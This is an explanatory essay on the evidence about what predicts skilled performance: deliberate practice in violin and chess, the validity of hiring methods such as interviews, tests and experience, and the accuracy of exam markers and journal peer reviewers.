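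| Group | Berlin: hours alone by age 18 | Cleveland: hours alone by age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

As in Berlin, the least accomplished violinists in Cleveland had practised far less than the others. But the best violinists had practised less on average than the good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported statistics are consistent with the best group having practised anywhere from about 5,200 hours less than the good group to 2,000 hours more, a range that only just excludes the gap found in Berlin.

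The two top groups in Cleveland may also have been closer in skill. In Berlin, the best violinists had succeeded in an average of 2.9 competitions and the good ones in 0.6, a clear difference. In Cleveland, the averages were 13.3 and 8.7, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If professors can barely tell two groups apart, the groups are unlikely to differ much in hours of practice.

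Macnamara and Maitra say that practice explained 26% of the variance in violinists' skill in their Cleveland replication, compared with 48% in the original Berlin study. These figures aren't comparable, because the 48% comes from combining Berlin's two top groups and the 26% comes from keeping all three groups separate. The published Berlin results give about 38% with three groups. The interval around the Cleveland figure runs from 3% to 44%, so the effect may be as large as it was in Berlin. The replication is stronger evidence against a different claim, that practice separates excellent violinists from very good ones.

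### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and Harwell mainly objected that most of the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis didn't measure deliberate practice. Some counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. For one study of athletes, Macnamara and her co-authors combined several activities, including individual coaching and watching the sport on television. International athletes had received eight times as much individual coaching as state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much television.

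Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, repeats the objection to counting lectures and private study. Ericsson (2016) objects similarly to the later meta-analysis of sport, saying that 9 of its 52 results weren't pure measures of practice.

Ericsson and Harwell therefore went back through the 2014 data and kept only results that met three conditions:

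- The study measured superior performance that people could reproduce, such as a chess rating, instead of relying on grades or a coach's opinion.
- The practice aimed to improve that same performance.
- People practised alone or with individual supervision.

Only 14 of the original 157 results met all three criteria. In those 14, practice and performance correlated at 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

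They then corrected for measurement error. If people misremember their hours at random, the correlation with performance will be weaker than the true one. The correction divides the share of variance by the reliability of each measure. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

On these assumptions, practice explains 61% of the variance. This result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of memory, and would fall to 46% if that reliability were 0.8. The correction also assumes that people's errors are unrelated to their skill. If successful musicians exaggerate how hard they worked, the original correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

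Critics of the theory have also corrected for measurement error. In *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (2014), Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues estimated that practice explains about a third of the differences between people in both music and chess, while the theory's defenders put the share at nearly two-thirds. Either figure would make practice a strong predictor, but even the higher one leaves a good deal unexplained. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in the 1993 paper, that innate ability plays no important role apart from height and body size in some sports.

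Ericsson's stricter definition also made little difference. In his and Harwell's analysis, performance correlated at 0.56 with practice under a teacher and at 0.51 with self-directed practice, a difference that could be due to chance. Macnamara and Maitra found that teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance in violin skill, slightly less than the 26% for all solitary practice. They also point out that Ericsson's definition sometimes included practice that performers designed themselves and sometimes excluded it.

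Eight studies measured both focused practice and "naïve" practice, such as playing games with friends. Both correlated with performance, focused practice at 0.51 and naïve practice at 0.39. People who play more also tend to practise more, so these studies can't fully separate the benefits of each.

Ericsson and Harwell have a stronger case about professions, because no study of professions met their three conditions. The figure of under 1% therefore shows only that the hours researchers had counted predicted performance poorly. One study in the meta-analysis looked at football referees, who must judge quickly and accurately. Its researchers said that most of the practice the referees reported had little to do with making correct calls, and suggested looking for ways to practise decisions outside matches.

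### The hours it takes to become a chess master

Violin studies depend on professors to say who plays best. Chess has a better measure, the Elo rating, which rises when a player does better than expected against rated opponents and falls when the player does worse. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76. Masters have ratings of at least 2200, and most grandmasters are above 2500.

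In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had spent on chess, alone and with others, in each year of their lives. Old rating lists showed when 34 of them had become masters.

| Hours before reaching master level | Average | Fastest player | Slowest player |
|---|---|---|---|
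| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including tournaments | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The slowest player needed almost eight times as many total hours as the fastest, and for study alone the ratio was 22 to 1. The table leaves out everyone who never became a master, including some who had spent more than 25,000 hours on the game.

Faulty memory can't easily explain such a wide range. The totals had a standard deviation of 5,538 hours. If their reliability is 0.6, as Ericsson and Harwell assume for remembered practice, the standard deviation of the true totals would still be about 4,300 hours.

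Ericsson and Harwell suggest that some players went through periods of less serious study, which would add hours without adding much skill. This is plausible, but they understate the variation in hours that needs explaining. They give the range for solitary practice as 1,612 to 14,196 hours, but that is Gobet and Campitelli's range for practice with others.

Practice still mattered a great deal. Gobet and Campitelli's formula for predicting ratings adds 243 points for every tenfold increase in hours of practice with others, and 168 points for players who have had a coach. Doubling the hours therefore adds about 73 points, enough to raise a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.60 against an opponent who was previously their equal. The gain is the same from 1,000 to 2,000 hours as from 10,000 to 20,000, so each extra hour adds less for a more experienced player.

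In this sample, hours spent on chess with others predicted ratings at least as well as hours spent studying alone, although the hours with others included tournament games, which Ericsson counts as work. Tournament chess may teach more than most work because players learn the result within hours and often go over the game with their opponents afterwards to find the mistakes.

The large differences in hours suggest that some people learn chess much faster than others. Starting age is part of the reason. About 24% of the players who took up chess seriously by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with 2% of those who started later. Gobet and Campitelli still found a link between an early start and a higher rating after accounting for total practice. Burgoyne (2019) also found that early starters had an advantage over later starters with the same amount of experience,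 but found no sign that formal instruction made serious study more effective.

Children may learn chess more easily than adults, or children with a gift for chess may start earlier. The evidence for any specific talent is mixed. Gobet and Campitelli describe one study that linked chess to visual and spatial ability in young players and another that found no such link in adults.

Two people who have practiced for the same number of hours may differ enormously in skill, even in a game with clear rules and quick results. An employer can therefore learn far more about how well someone plays from a rating based on recent games than from their hours of practice.

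### Practice cases for professionals

Professionals can't replay a real case, but they can practise on old cases with known answers. A trainee judges a case, sees the answer immediately and moves on to another that tests the same weakness. Mammogram readers already do something like this with the PERFORMS test sets.

The advantage of practice is greatest where the important cases are rare. A passport officer may check hundreds of applications for every impostor, but a set of 400 practice pairs could include 200 impostors, with the answer shown after each pair. This would be equivalent to the batter's several hundred pitches.

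In laboratory research, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average gain of 0.18 from repeated practice. A gain of that size would raise someone's correlation from 0.40 to 0.58, which means ranking about 70% of pairs correctly instead of 63%. Most of the participants weren't professionals, and the tasks were often artificial, so working doctors or passport officers might gain less.

Practice cases should come with explanations, since those studies found no clear benefit from showing outcomes alone. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a practice film should be shown where it was and which signs indicated it, much as a violin teacher explains what went wrong in a passage.

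Practice cases also need trustworthy answers. If senior colleagues choose the "correct" ones, trainees will learn their mistakes too.

Trainees may also learn the wrong threshold. An officer used to seeing an impostor in half the pairs could challenge too many honest travellers. An agency could find out whether the practice helps by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its staff, then testing everyone on new cases in which impostors are much rarer.

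## What predicts performance in hiring research

Few professions have anything like a chess rating, so employers choosing between strangers rely on interviews, tests and CVs. Psychologists have studied for more than a century which of these predict job performance. Most of the jobs studied don't involve expert judgment, but the research lets us directly compare years of experience and education with tests of what a person can do.

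### From test scores to a validity coefficient

Suppose a company gives 200 applicants a test, hires 100 of them and asks supervisors to rate the new employees a year later. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the test scores and the ratings. The raw correlation usually understates how well the test predicts job performance, and researchers try to correct it in two ways.

One correction is for error in the ratings. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. No test can predict the random part of a rating, so researchers divide the raw correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.36. They don't correct for error in the test, because the employer has to use the test with its errors.

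The other correction is for range restriction, since the company has no ratings for the 100 people it turned away. If it hired the half with the highest test scores, the spread of scores among its employees is only about 60% of the spread among applicants. The correction is

r = r′U / √(1 + r′²(U² − 1))

where r′ is the correlation among employees and U is the applicants' spread divided by the employees' spread, which here is 1.67. The 0.36 becomes 0.54. Together the two corrections have almost doubled the original figure, so a good deal depends on getting U right.

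### The 1998 ranking and the 2022 revision

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard reference for more than twenty years. It summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. In that research, work samples predicted job performance best, closely followed by structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale.

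Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and lowered most of the estimates. The table compares the old and new figures. The education figure comes from the NSW Public Service Commission's *Validity of assessment methods in predicting job performance*, which reproduces some of the 1998 values.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
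|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | No new estimate | Unknown |

The last column shows how much validity varies from one workplace to another. Structured interviews have the highest average, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. A cautious employer might prefer a method with a lower average and a better worst case.

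For each of the three best predictors in the table's 2022 column, applicants do the job, describe how they would do it or show what they know about it. Knowledge tests predict performance better when they cover knowledge relevant to the job. Sackett and colleagues report a raw validity of 0.31 for tests written for the job in question, but 0.22 when the average includes tests of irrelevant knowledge, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers.

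### Corrections from one kind of study applied to another

In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later check how well those hired perform. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the company and compare the scores with current ratings. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80% of validity studies, but they include no applicants, so researchers can't calculate U from them. Researchers who pooled the evidence usually took the average U from the predictive studies and applied it to the concurrent studies too.

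Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects the concurrent studies. The employees in such a study got their jobs some other way, perhaps through an interview. Choosing people by interview narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that interview and test results are related. Among different hiring methods, the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find were around 0.5. If the company hired the best half of applicants by interview, and interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, the spread of test scores among employees is

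√(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.92

of the spread among applicants. U is then 1.09, not the 1.67 that applies when the company hires on the test itself.

Imagine 100 studies of a test whose true validity is 0.36, with ratings that contain no error. Twenty are predictive studies at companies that hired the top half of applicants on the test, and their correlations are about 0.23. The other 80 are concurrent studies, with correlations of about 0.33. The average is 0.31. Correcting it for range restriction with the predictive studies' U of 1.67 gives 0.48, which is a third too high.

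The cognitive ability figure also had a problem with its correction for range restriction. The figure came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service developed to match people to jobs. For jobs of medium complexity, the raw validity was 0.28, which became 0.36 after correction for unreliable ratings and 0.51 after correction for range restriction. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and treated their spread as the applicants' spread. That gave a U, the ratio of the applicants' spread to the spread of employees within a job, of 1.5. In a later set of 264 similar studies, U was only 1.06.

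Sackett and colleagues decided they had no trustworthy U for these studies, so they did not correct for range restriction. They also included jobs of every complexity and added studies from Europe. With these choices, they arrived at 0.31.

Other figures in the table fell for different reasons. The estimate for work samples dropped from 0.54 to 0.33 because a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced a 1974 literature review. The experience figure changed because the old one measured something else.

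### Replies from defenders of the older figures

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, describe conditions in which range restriction also matters in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but they say this requires a test that correlates above 0.70 with whatever the company used to hire people and a company that hired a tenth of its applicants or fewer. They think few studies meet both conditions. In a reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they add that researchers should correct for range restriction whenever they have the necessary information about applicants.

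Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object more broadly. Companies often re-examine tests they already use, so the employees in a concurrent study may well have been hired using the test. The worst performers also leave and the best are promoted, which narrows the spread at both ends. The two argue that the measured spread matters, whatever narrowed it, and the Employment Service had recorded the spread in every sample. They also argue that leaving out an uncertain correction is not cautious, since an estimate that is too low is still biased.

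The objection about the missing correction is fair, but it doesn't justify the full 0.51. According to an earlier study that both sides cite, the spread among applicants for a particular job is about 10% smaller than in the whole workforce. Reducing Hunter's U by 10% gives a validity of about 0.46 for jobs of medium complexity. Using the U of 1.06 from the later studies gives 0.38.

The example of the 100 studies suggests a way to test the two positions. If predictive studies were much more restricted than concurrent ones, they should find lower raw correlations for the same test. Ones and Viswesvaran cite reviews that found no such difference for ability tests, and infer that both kinds of study are restricted about equally. But the reviews would also find no difference if neither kind were restricted much. In the Employment Service's studies, for instance, employers never saw the applicants'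 scores, so they couldn't have used them to choose whom to hire.

Fine (2025) made a more direct comparison, using consumers at two large financial institutions. The study used the same test and measure of performance for existing customers and for applicants whose scores weren't restricted, and the test's validity didn't differ significantly between the two groups. That gives Sackett and colleagues some support, though the study included no employees or job applicants. The applicants had also tried to make a good impression, which might have lowered the test's validity among them and hidden a difference.

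Meanwhile, the estimate for cognitive ability had fallen again. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts it at 0.23. They suggest this may be because fewer people now work in manufacturing and supervisors' ratings take more account of teamwork. Critics answer that modern jobs demand more thinking, and that the 113 studies may overrepresent research meant to promote rival tests. They also find it odd that job-knowledge tests predict performance so well when cognitive ability is a main cause of job knowledge.

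The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Ability correlates with job knowledge at about 0.48, and job knowledge correlates with performance at 0.40. If ability helped only by increasing job knowledge, its validity would be 0.48 × 0.40, or 0.19, which isn't far from the newest estimate.

In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes trace the argument to earlier disputes over the same Employment Service data. The argument was still going in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, a group that includes several of the critics, published a paper on ability testing.

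The dispute matters little to an employer who uses several methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common predictors together have a validity of 0.61, or 0.56 if the employer gives cognitive ability no weight. With the older figures, dropping it would have cut validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Ability tests still have one clear advantage over work samples: they work for applicants who haven't learned the job yet.

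### Experience gained before hiring

The 1998 figure for experience came mostly from studies of whether current employees who had been in their job longer did it better. But an employer reading a CV needs to know whether experience gained at other organisations predicts performance in a new one.

Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined 81 samples in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*. Experience before hiring correlated at 0.06 with job performance (across 11,785 workers), 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left. The more experienced of two applicants would turn out to be the better performer about 52% of the time.

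Relevant experience predicted performance only slightly better than experience in general. When the measure counted only time in tasks, jobs or occupations related to the new job, the correlation with performance was 0.07. The dispute over corrections hardly affects this result, because the three studies with the necessary data had an average U of 1.05, which leaves 0.07 unchanged after rounding.

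The way companies choose whom to hire could still hide some of the value of experience. A company that hires someone with no experience has presumably seen other strengths, while a long career may have made up for weaknesses in someone else. Among the people hired, those with more experience would then tend to be slightly weaker in other ways, so experience would look unrelated to performance. The usual correction doesn't fix this because it only accounts for how much people's experience varies.

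Writing on LSE Blogs, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors offer two explanations for the weak result. Having held a job doesn't show how well a person did it, and jobs with the same title can be very different in different organisations. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2009) suggest a third explanation in *Unpacking Prior Experience*. They found that related experience improved performance by giving people relevant knowledge and skill, but that among people with similar knowledge and skill, those with more experience did worse. Dokko and colleagues attribute this to psychological factors that interfere when people bring what they have learned to a new organisation.

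If so, years of experience combine something useful with something harmful, and the employer would do better to measure the useful part directly, for example with a job-knowledge test. Such a test has a validity of 0.40, almost six times that of relevant experience.

Experience predicted performance a little better at the start of a job. Van Iddekinge told BusinessDay that the link was stronger after three months than after two or five years. Experienced recruits may settle in faster, or their managers may expect more of them and rate them more generously at first. A company hiring for a three-month contract therefore has more reason to ask for experience than one that hopes to keep its staff for years.

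The way researchers measured experience also mattered. A small number of studies counted the hours that pilots had flown or truck drivers had driven instead of their years in the job, and Van Iddekinge says in the same BusinessDay interview that hours were the better predictor. In the published analysis, this advantage of counting tasks applies to performance in training. It fits the evidence from mammogram readers, who can read very different numbers of cases in the same number of years. An older meta-analysis of 44 studies found an overall correlation of 0.27 between experience and performance. If, like most research of its time, it mainly measured experience in the current job, it can't help employers judge the experience that applicants bring from earlier jobs.

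More than 80% of the job advertisements in one analysis required or preferred experience. In the data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White people had on average about half a standard deviation more job experience than Black people, so requiring a minimum number of years would exclude a larger share of Black applicants than of White applicants while barely improving performance.

### Years of education

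The evidence on education is older and more limited. Sackett and colleagues left the figure of 0.10 unchanged because the original report contained too little information to check it. The report omitted how much the results varied between studies and, for several predictors, the number of studies or people.

Range restriction could make the correlation look too low, since nearly everyone in a job that requires a degree has one. If the spread of education among employees were half that among applicants, and Hunter hadn't already corrected for this, the true correlation would be about 0.20. Even then, education would predict performance only about as well as an unstructured interview and much less well than a test of job knowledge.

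Years of education also don't measure how much a person learned. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors list college grades among the better predictors of performance. Exam scores similarly predicted differences in performance among internists, who all had medical degrees.

### What an employer gains from a better predictor

Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979) describe the oldest way of interpreting a validity coefficient, the index of forecasting efficiency, which is 1 − √(1 − r²). It measures how much a predictor reduces the typical error in forecasting one person's performance. With a correlation (r) of 0.33, the reduction is under 6%, which makes the test seem hardly worth using.

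But an employer usually wants to pick good people from a large group, and doesn't need an exact forecast for each. If scores and performance follow bell curves, and the employer hires the share p of applicants with the highest scores, the average performance of those hired exceeds the average applicant's by

gain = r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations. Here z is the cut-off score and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. When the employer takes the top 10%, φ(z)/p is 1.755. The table applies this to the published validities. The last column gives the share of people hired who would still perform worse than the average applicant, using the 2022 estimates, or the 1998 estimate for education.

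| Basis for choosing the top 10% | Gain, 1998 estimate | Gain, 2022 estimate | Hired but below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.90 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.84 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Work sample | 0.95 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.90 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.67 | 0.33 | 37% |
| Years of experience | 0.32 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Years of education | 0.18 | No new estimate | 43% |

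Choosing at random would give no gain, and half of those hired would be below average. Choosing by years of experience is only slightly better. A work sample gives nearly five times the gain that experience does, but more than a quarter of the people who pass it would still be below average.

The gain depends on having plenty of applicants. An employer who has to hire half of them multiplies r by 0.80 instead of 1.755, so the gain from a work sample falls from 0.58 to 0.26. The formula also assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it, but the best candidates often have other offers.

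### Supervisors' ratings and accurate judgment

Most of these studies measured performance with supervisors' ratings, which are a doubtful guide to whether a professional's judgments are right. Supervisors' ratings of medical residents, for example, didn't predict death rates among the residents' patients. Ratings of "overall performance" may also include helpfulness or good conduct, and Sackett and colleagues complain that studies often don't say what the supervisors were rating.

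Correcting for unreliable ratings removes only random error, so it doesn't solve this problem. If interviewers and supervisors both overrate people who talk confidently, interview scores will predict ratings partly because of that shared bias, and the correction will make the interview look even more predictive.

So the table of validities doesn't directly show what predicts accuracy. Suppose a work sample correlates at 0.33 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.30 with accuracy. Mathematically, the work sample's correlation with accuracy could then be anything from about −0.80 to almost 1. The correlation would probably be in the upper part of that range for a work sample using real cases with known answers, as the face-matching tests for police super-recognisers suggest, but the hiring studies can't establish this.

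The closest thing to a measure of accuracy in this research comes from the US Army's Project A in the 1980s. Trained observers watched soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio and recorded on a checklist which steps they did correctly. Soldiers being watched for a short time presumably tried their hardest, whereas supervisors' ratings also reflect how hard people work on an ordinary day. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict performance at full effort better than everyday performance. An employer who mainly wants correct answers may therefore get more from an ability test than its correlation with supervisors' ratings suggests.

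## Exam markers and journal reviewers

Most hiring studies rely on supervisors' impressions of people doing different work. Exam boards can measure performance better, because they can give dozens of markers the same pupils' answers and compare the marks. Some scientific journals also have records of reviewers' performance, because their editors rate every review from the scientists who advise them on whether to publish a paper. Markers and reviewers both grade open-ended work, and researchers have tested whether experience or qualifications make them better at it.

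### How exam boards check markers

Pupils in England take GCSE exams at 16, and many go on to A-levels. The exam board AQA sets and marks about half of those taken in the UK. According to AQA's *Inside Assessment* (2019), its markers should have suitable academic qualifications and recent experience of teaching the subject at the same level.

Markers work from a mark scheme, a rubric for each question. Before they start, they go through standardisation, in which they mark answers that a senior examiner has already marked and get feedback on the differences. The largest acceptable difference is called the tolerance, and *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* says that for many exams, examiners must mark within it to be accepted. Some exam boards have moved part of this process online. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014)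 describes several studies that report no loss of accuracy from online training.

Boards use seeded items to keep checking markers once live marking begins. A senior examiner or panel marks these answers in advance, and the software mixes them at random with the other answers on a marker's screen. Markers don't know which answers are seeds, and anyone who fails a set number has to stop. AQA's markers marked about 12 million seeds in 2018. The standard tolerance for differing from the preset mark is zero for questions worth up to three marks and five marks for questions worth more than 30.

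Yaw Bimpeh, a statistician at AQA, calculated how many seeds (pre-marked answers used to check markers) a board needs. With a tolerance of one mark, 80% assurance of detecting marking error requires 19 seeds on a four-mark question and 57 on a seven-mark question. In his example, ten markers marked an average of about 20 seeds on each of six questions. In 12 of the 60 cases, the marker had too few seeds for 80% assurance.

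On a two-mark question, one marker's marks fell outside the allowed tolerance on 9 of 26 seeds (answers with agreed marks, used to check markers), and another's on none of 22. Bimpeh's method cleared both markers because it flags a marker only when the evidence of error is strong. But the first marker's true error rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 54%. Even at 19%, almost one pupil in five would get a wrong mark on that question.

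### Biology, mathematics and physics

Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, tested five groups of markers on an international GCSE biology exam. Every marker marked the same 50 answers to each of 23 questions, after practising on at least 15 others. Suto and Nádas measured how often each marker gave exactly the same mark as the Principal Examiner, the examiner in charge.

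| Group | Markers | Same mark as the Principal Examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 8 | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never marked | 9 | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 8 | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 9 | 88% |
| Non-graduates | 7 | 87% |

On 13 of the questions, markers only had to do something simple, such as look for a particular word or number, and every group was almost perfect. The other ten required more interpretation and accounted for most of the differences between groups. If every group had marked the simple questions perfectly, the experienced examiners would have agreed with the Principal Examiner on about 86% of answers to the other ten, and the non-graduates on about 70%.

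Suto and Nádas then ranked the markers' characteristics by how well they predicted accuracy on the ten harder questions. A marker's highest level of education in any subject was the best predictor, followed by education in a relevant subject, teaching experience and marking experience. They suggest that the main skill is reading a mark scheme as its author intended, which graduates in any subject can usually do.

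The group averages don't obviously fit that ranking. Graduates in other subjects beat non-graduates by only one point, while teachers beat biology graduates by three and experienced examiners beat teachers by two. Suto and Nádas explain that markers with more marking experience also tended to have more general education, which would account for much of their apparent advantage. Their explanation may be right, but a study of about 40 people can't separate the two factors well.

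Their earlier study of GCSE mathematics and physics supports their conclusion more directly, because graduates in the relevant subject who had never taught or marked were as accurate as people who had done both. Pointer's *Who should mark our science exams?* used seeds to compare the sciences and concluded that GCSE science markers were about equally suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics.

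### English and teaching experience

*Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2006) examined the marking of an English test that pupils in England took at 14. The test had 13 short reading questions, a longer piece of writing and two tasks on Shakespeare. Fifty-seven markers trained for two days and then marked the work of the same 98 pupils. All had English degrees, so the groups of markers differed only in how much they had taught and marked.

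| | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markers | 17 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Correlation with the chief marker: whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation: Shakespeare reading | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation: Shakespeare writing | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average difference from the chief marker's total, out of 100 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
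| Pupils given the same overall level | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

The groups' correlations with the chief marker did not differ significantly on the short reading questions or the general writing task. Graduates did significantly worse than experienced markers on the Shakespeare tasks, which also lowered the graduates' correlation for the whole test. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that teachers had a better idea of what 14-year-olds learn about Shakespeare in class.

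By the last two measures in the table, experience made no significant difference. A correlation shows whether two markers put pupils in the same order, so someone who gave every pupil five marks too few would still correlate perfectly with the chief marker. The experienced markers matched his order better than the graduates did, but their totals were just as far from his, perhaps because some were consistently harsh or lenient. A board can correct for that by adjusting a marker's scores, as AQA used to do, but it can't correct erratic marking. Experience would be more useful to a board that makes such adjustments.

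About 40% of pupils got a different overall level from the one the chief marker's scores would have given them, regardless of who did the marking, though the difference was nearly always a single level. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite an analysis in which up to 15% of candidates changed grade when two sets of marks correlated at 0.98, and 40% to 50% changed grade when the correlation was 0.90.

In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) asked 97 GCSE English examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects to mark 199 part-scripts. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

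This study of 359 markers is the best evidence that exam boards could recruit people who have never taught. But some groups found certain questions harder to mark reliably, and Meadows and Billington couldn't predict which questions from surface features such as the maximum mark, so a board would have to test people from each group on each question.

### Essays

Markers are more likely to disagree about essays than about short answers. In an AQA study of A-level psychology, 43 people marked several kinds of question. On the short-answer question, 98% of their marks were within tolerance of the Principal Examiner's, compared with 72% on a 12-mark discussion question. Markers were also less confident about the longer answers and more likely to change their minds about them.

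AQA concludes that trained novices can mark short answers as accurately as people with teaching and marking experience in the subject, but that people with this experience have the least difficulty with long answers. Long answers don't always require a specialist, though. Royal-Dawson and Baird describe a 1998 study in which lay markers reached a similar standard to experienced ones on essays for a business school admissions test. Those essays tested analytical writing, so markers didn't need to know what candidates had learned in class.

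Teaching a range of texts may matter more than knowing one text well. Claire Whitehouse of AQA examined the marking of A-level-style literature essays worth 40 marks, for which students chose from 18 questions on different texts. Examiners who specialised in the student's chosen text were no closer to the senior examiner's marks. But for each additional text an examiner taught, the difference fell by 0.27 marks on average. An examiner who taught five texts would be about 1.1 marks closer than one who taught a single text. (AQA gives 1.35, which counts five additional texts instead of four.) Whitehouse suggests that teaching several texts helps examiners recognise skills common to all of them, though better teachers may also be given a wider range of texts to teach.

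Exam boards' records can make years of marking look more valuable than they are, because boards rehire reliable markers and drop poor ones. In one study that Royal-Dawson and Baird cite, years of marking was the only personal characteristic of experienced markers that predicted better marking. But the longest-serving markers have also passed the most rounds of selection.

### Training and experience of journal reviewers

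The journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* has long asked its editors to rate every review from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared four years of these ratings with a survey of the reviewers' backgrounds. In the data, 32 editors rated 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers, who had finished their medical training an average of 15.7 years earlier.

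Academic rank, formal training in appraising research and having led a funded project didn't predict better reviews. After adjustment for other factors, reviewers at university-run hospitals had 85% higher odds of writing an acceptable review (a rating of 3 or more). If 92% of other reviewers' work were acceptable, about 95% or 96% of these reviewers' work would be. Experience of assessing grant applications had a similar effect. Among acceptable reviews, those by members of a journal's editorial board had 79% higher odds of being rated 4 or 5, while those by members of a research ethics board had 28% lower odds.

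Together, these characteristics were almost useless for picking reviewers. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, Callaham and Tercier's statistical model would identify the acceptable one 52% of the time. Given an excellent review and a satisfactory one, it would identify the excellent one 53% of the time. The second figure may be slightly too low, since the association with editorial board membership alone implies about 56%, but even 56% would be a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

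Callaham and Tercier's abstract also lists relative youth as a predictor. Reviewers ten years or less out of training wrote better reviews in the unadjusted comparison, but age isn't among the significant predictors in the adjusted results.

Range restriction probably weakened all of these associations. The journal stops using reviewers who regularly get low ratings, so only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory. None of the reviewers were new, either. The results show that a CV is a poor guide to which established reviewers are best, but an editor choosing among strangers might learn more from one.

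Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question. Black and colleagues (1998) studied reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, using quality ratings from four editors. Reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, which means an editor relying on these characteristics would pick the better of two reviews about 55% of the time. Academic posts, publications and editorial board membership didn't predict quality, nor did the time reviewers said they had spent.

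A 1993 study by Evans and colleagues seems to contradict this. Reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top academic institution, knew the editor personally and didn't know who had written the manuscript. Reviewers with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. However, only 4% of reviewers had all four, and editors may also have been generous to people they knew.

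Callaham and McCulloch followed reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* for 14 years to see whether they improved with practice. The science editors' association EASE reports in *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011) that editors' ratings of most reviewers declined slowly but steadily. Science News' *Peer review* says that reviewers differed mainly in how fast their ratings declined. Following the same people avoids comparing veterans with a different generation of beginners, but the editors' standards could have risen during that time.

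Reviewers' work may get worse because they become busier or less motivated. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers spend more time on each review, but Black found that time spent didn't predict quality, which counts against this explanation. A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the decline either. Callaham and Tercier report that conventional reviewer training had shown no effect, citing research that includes two randomised trials of written feedback from editors.

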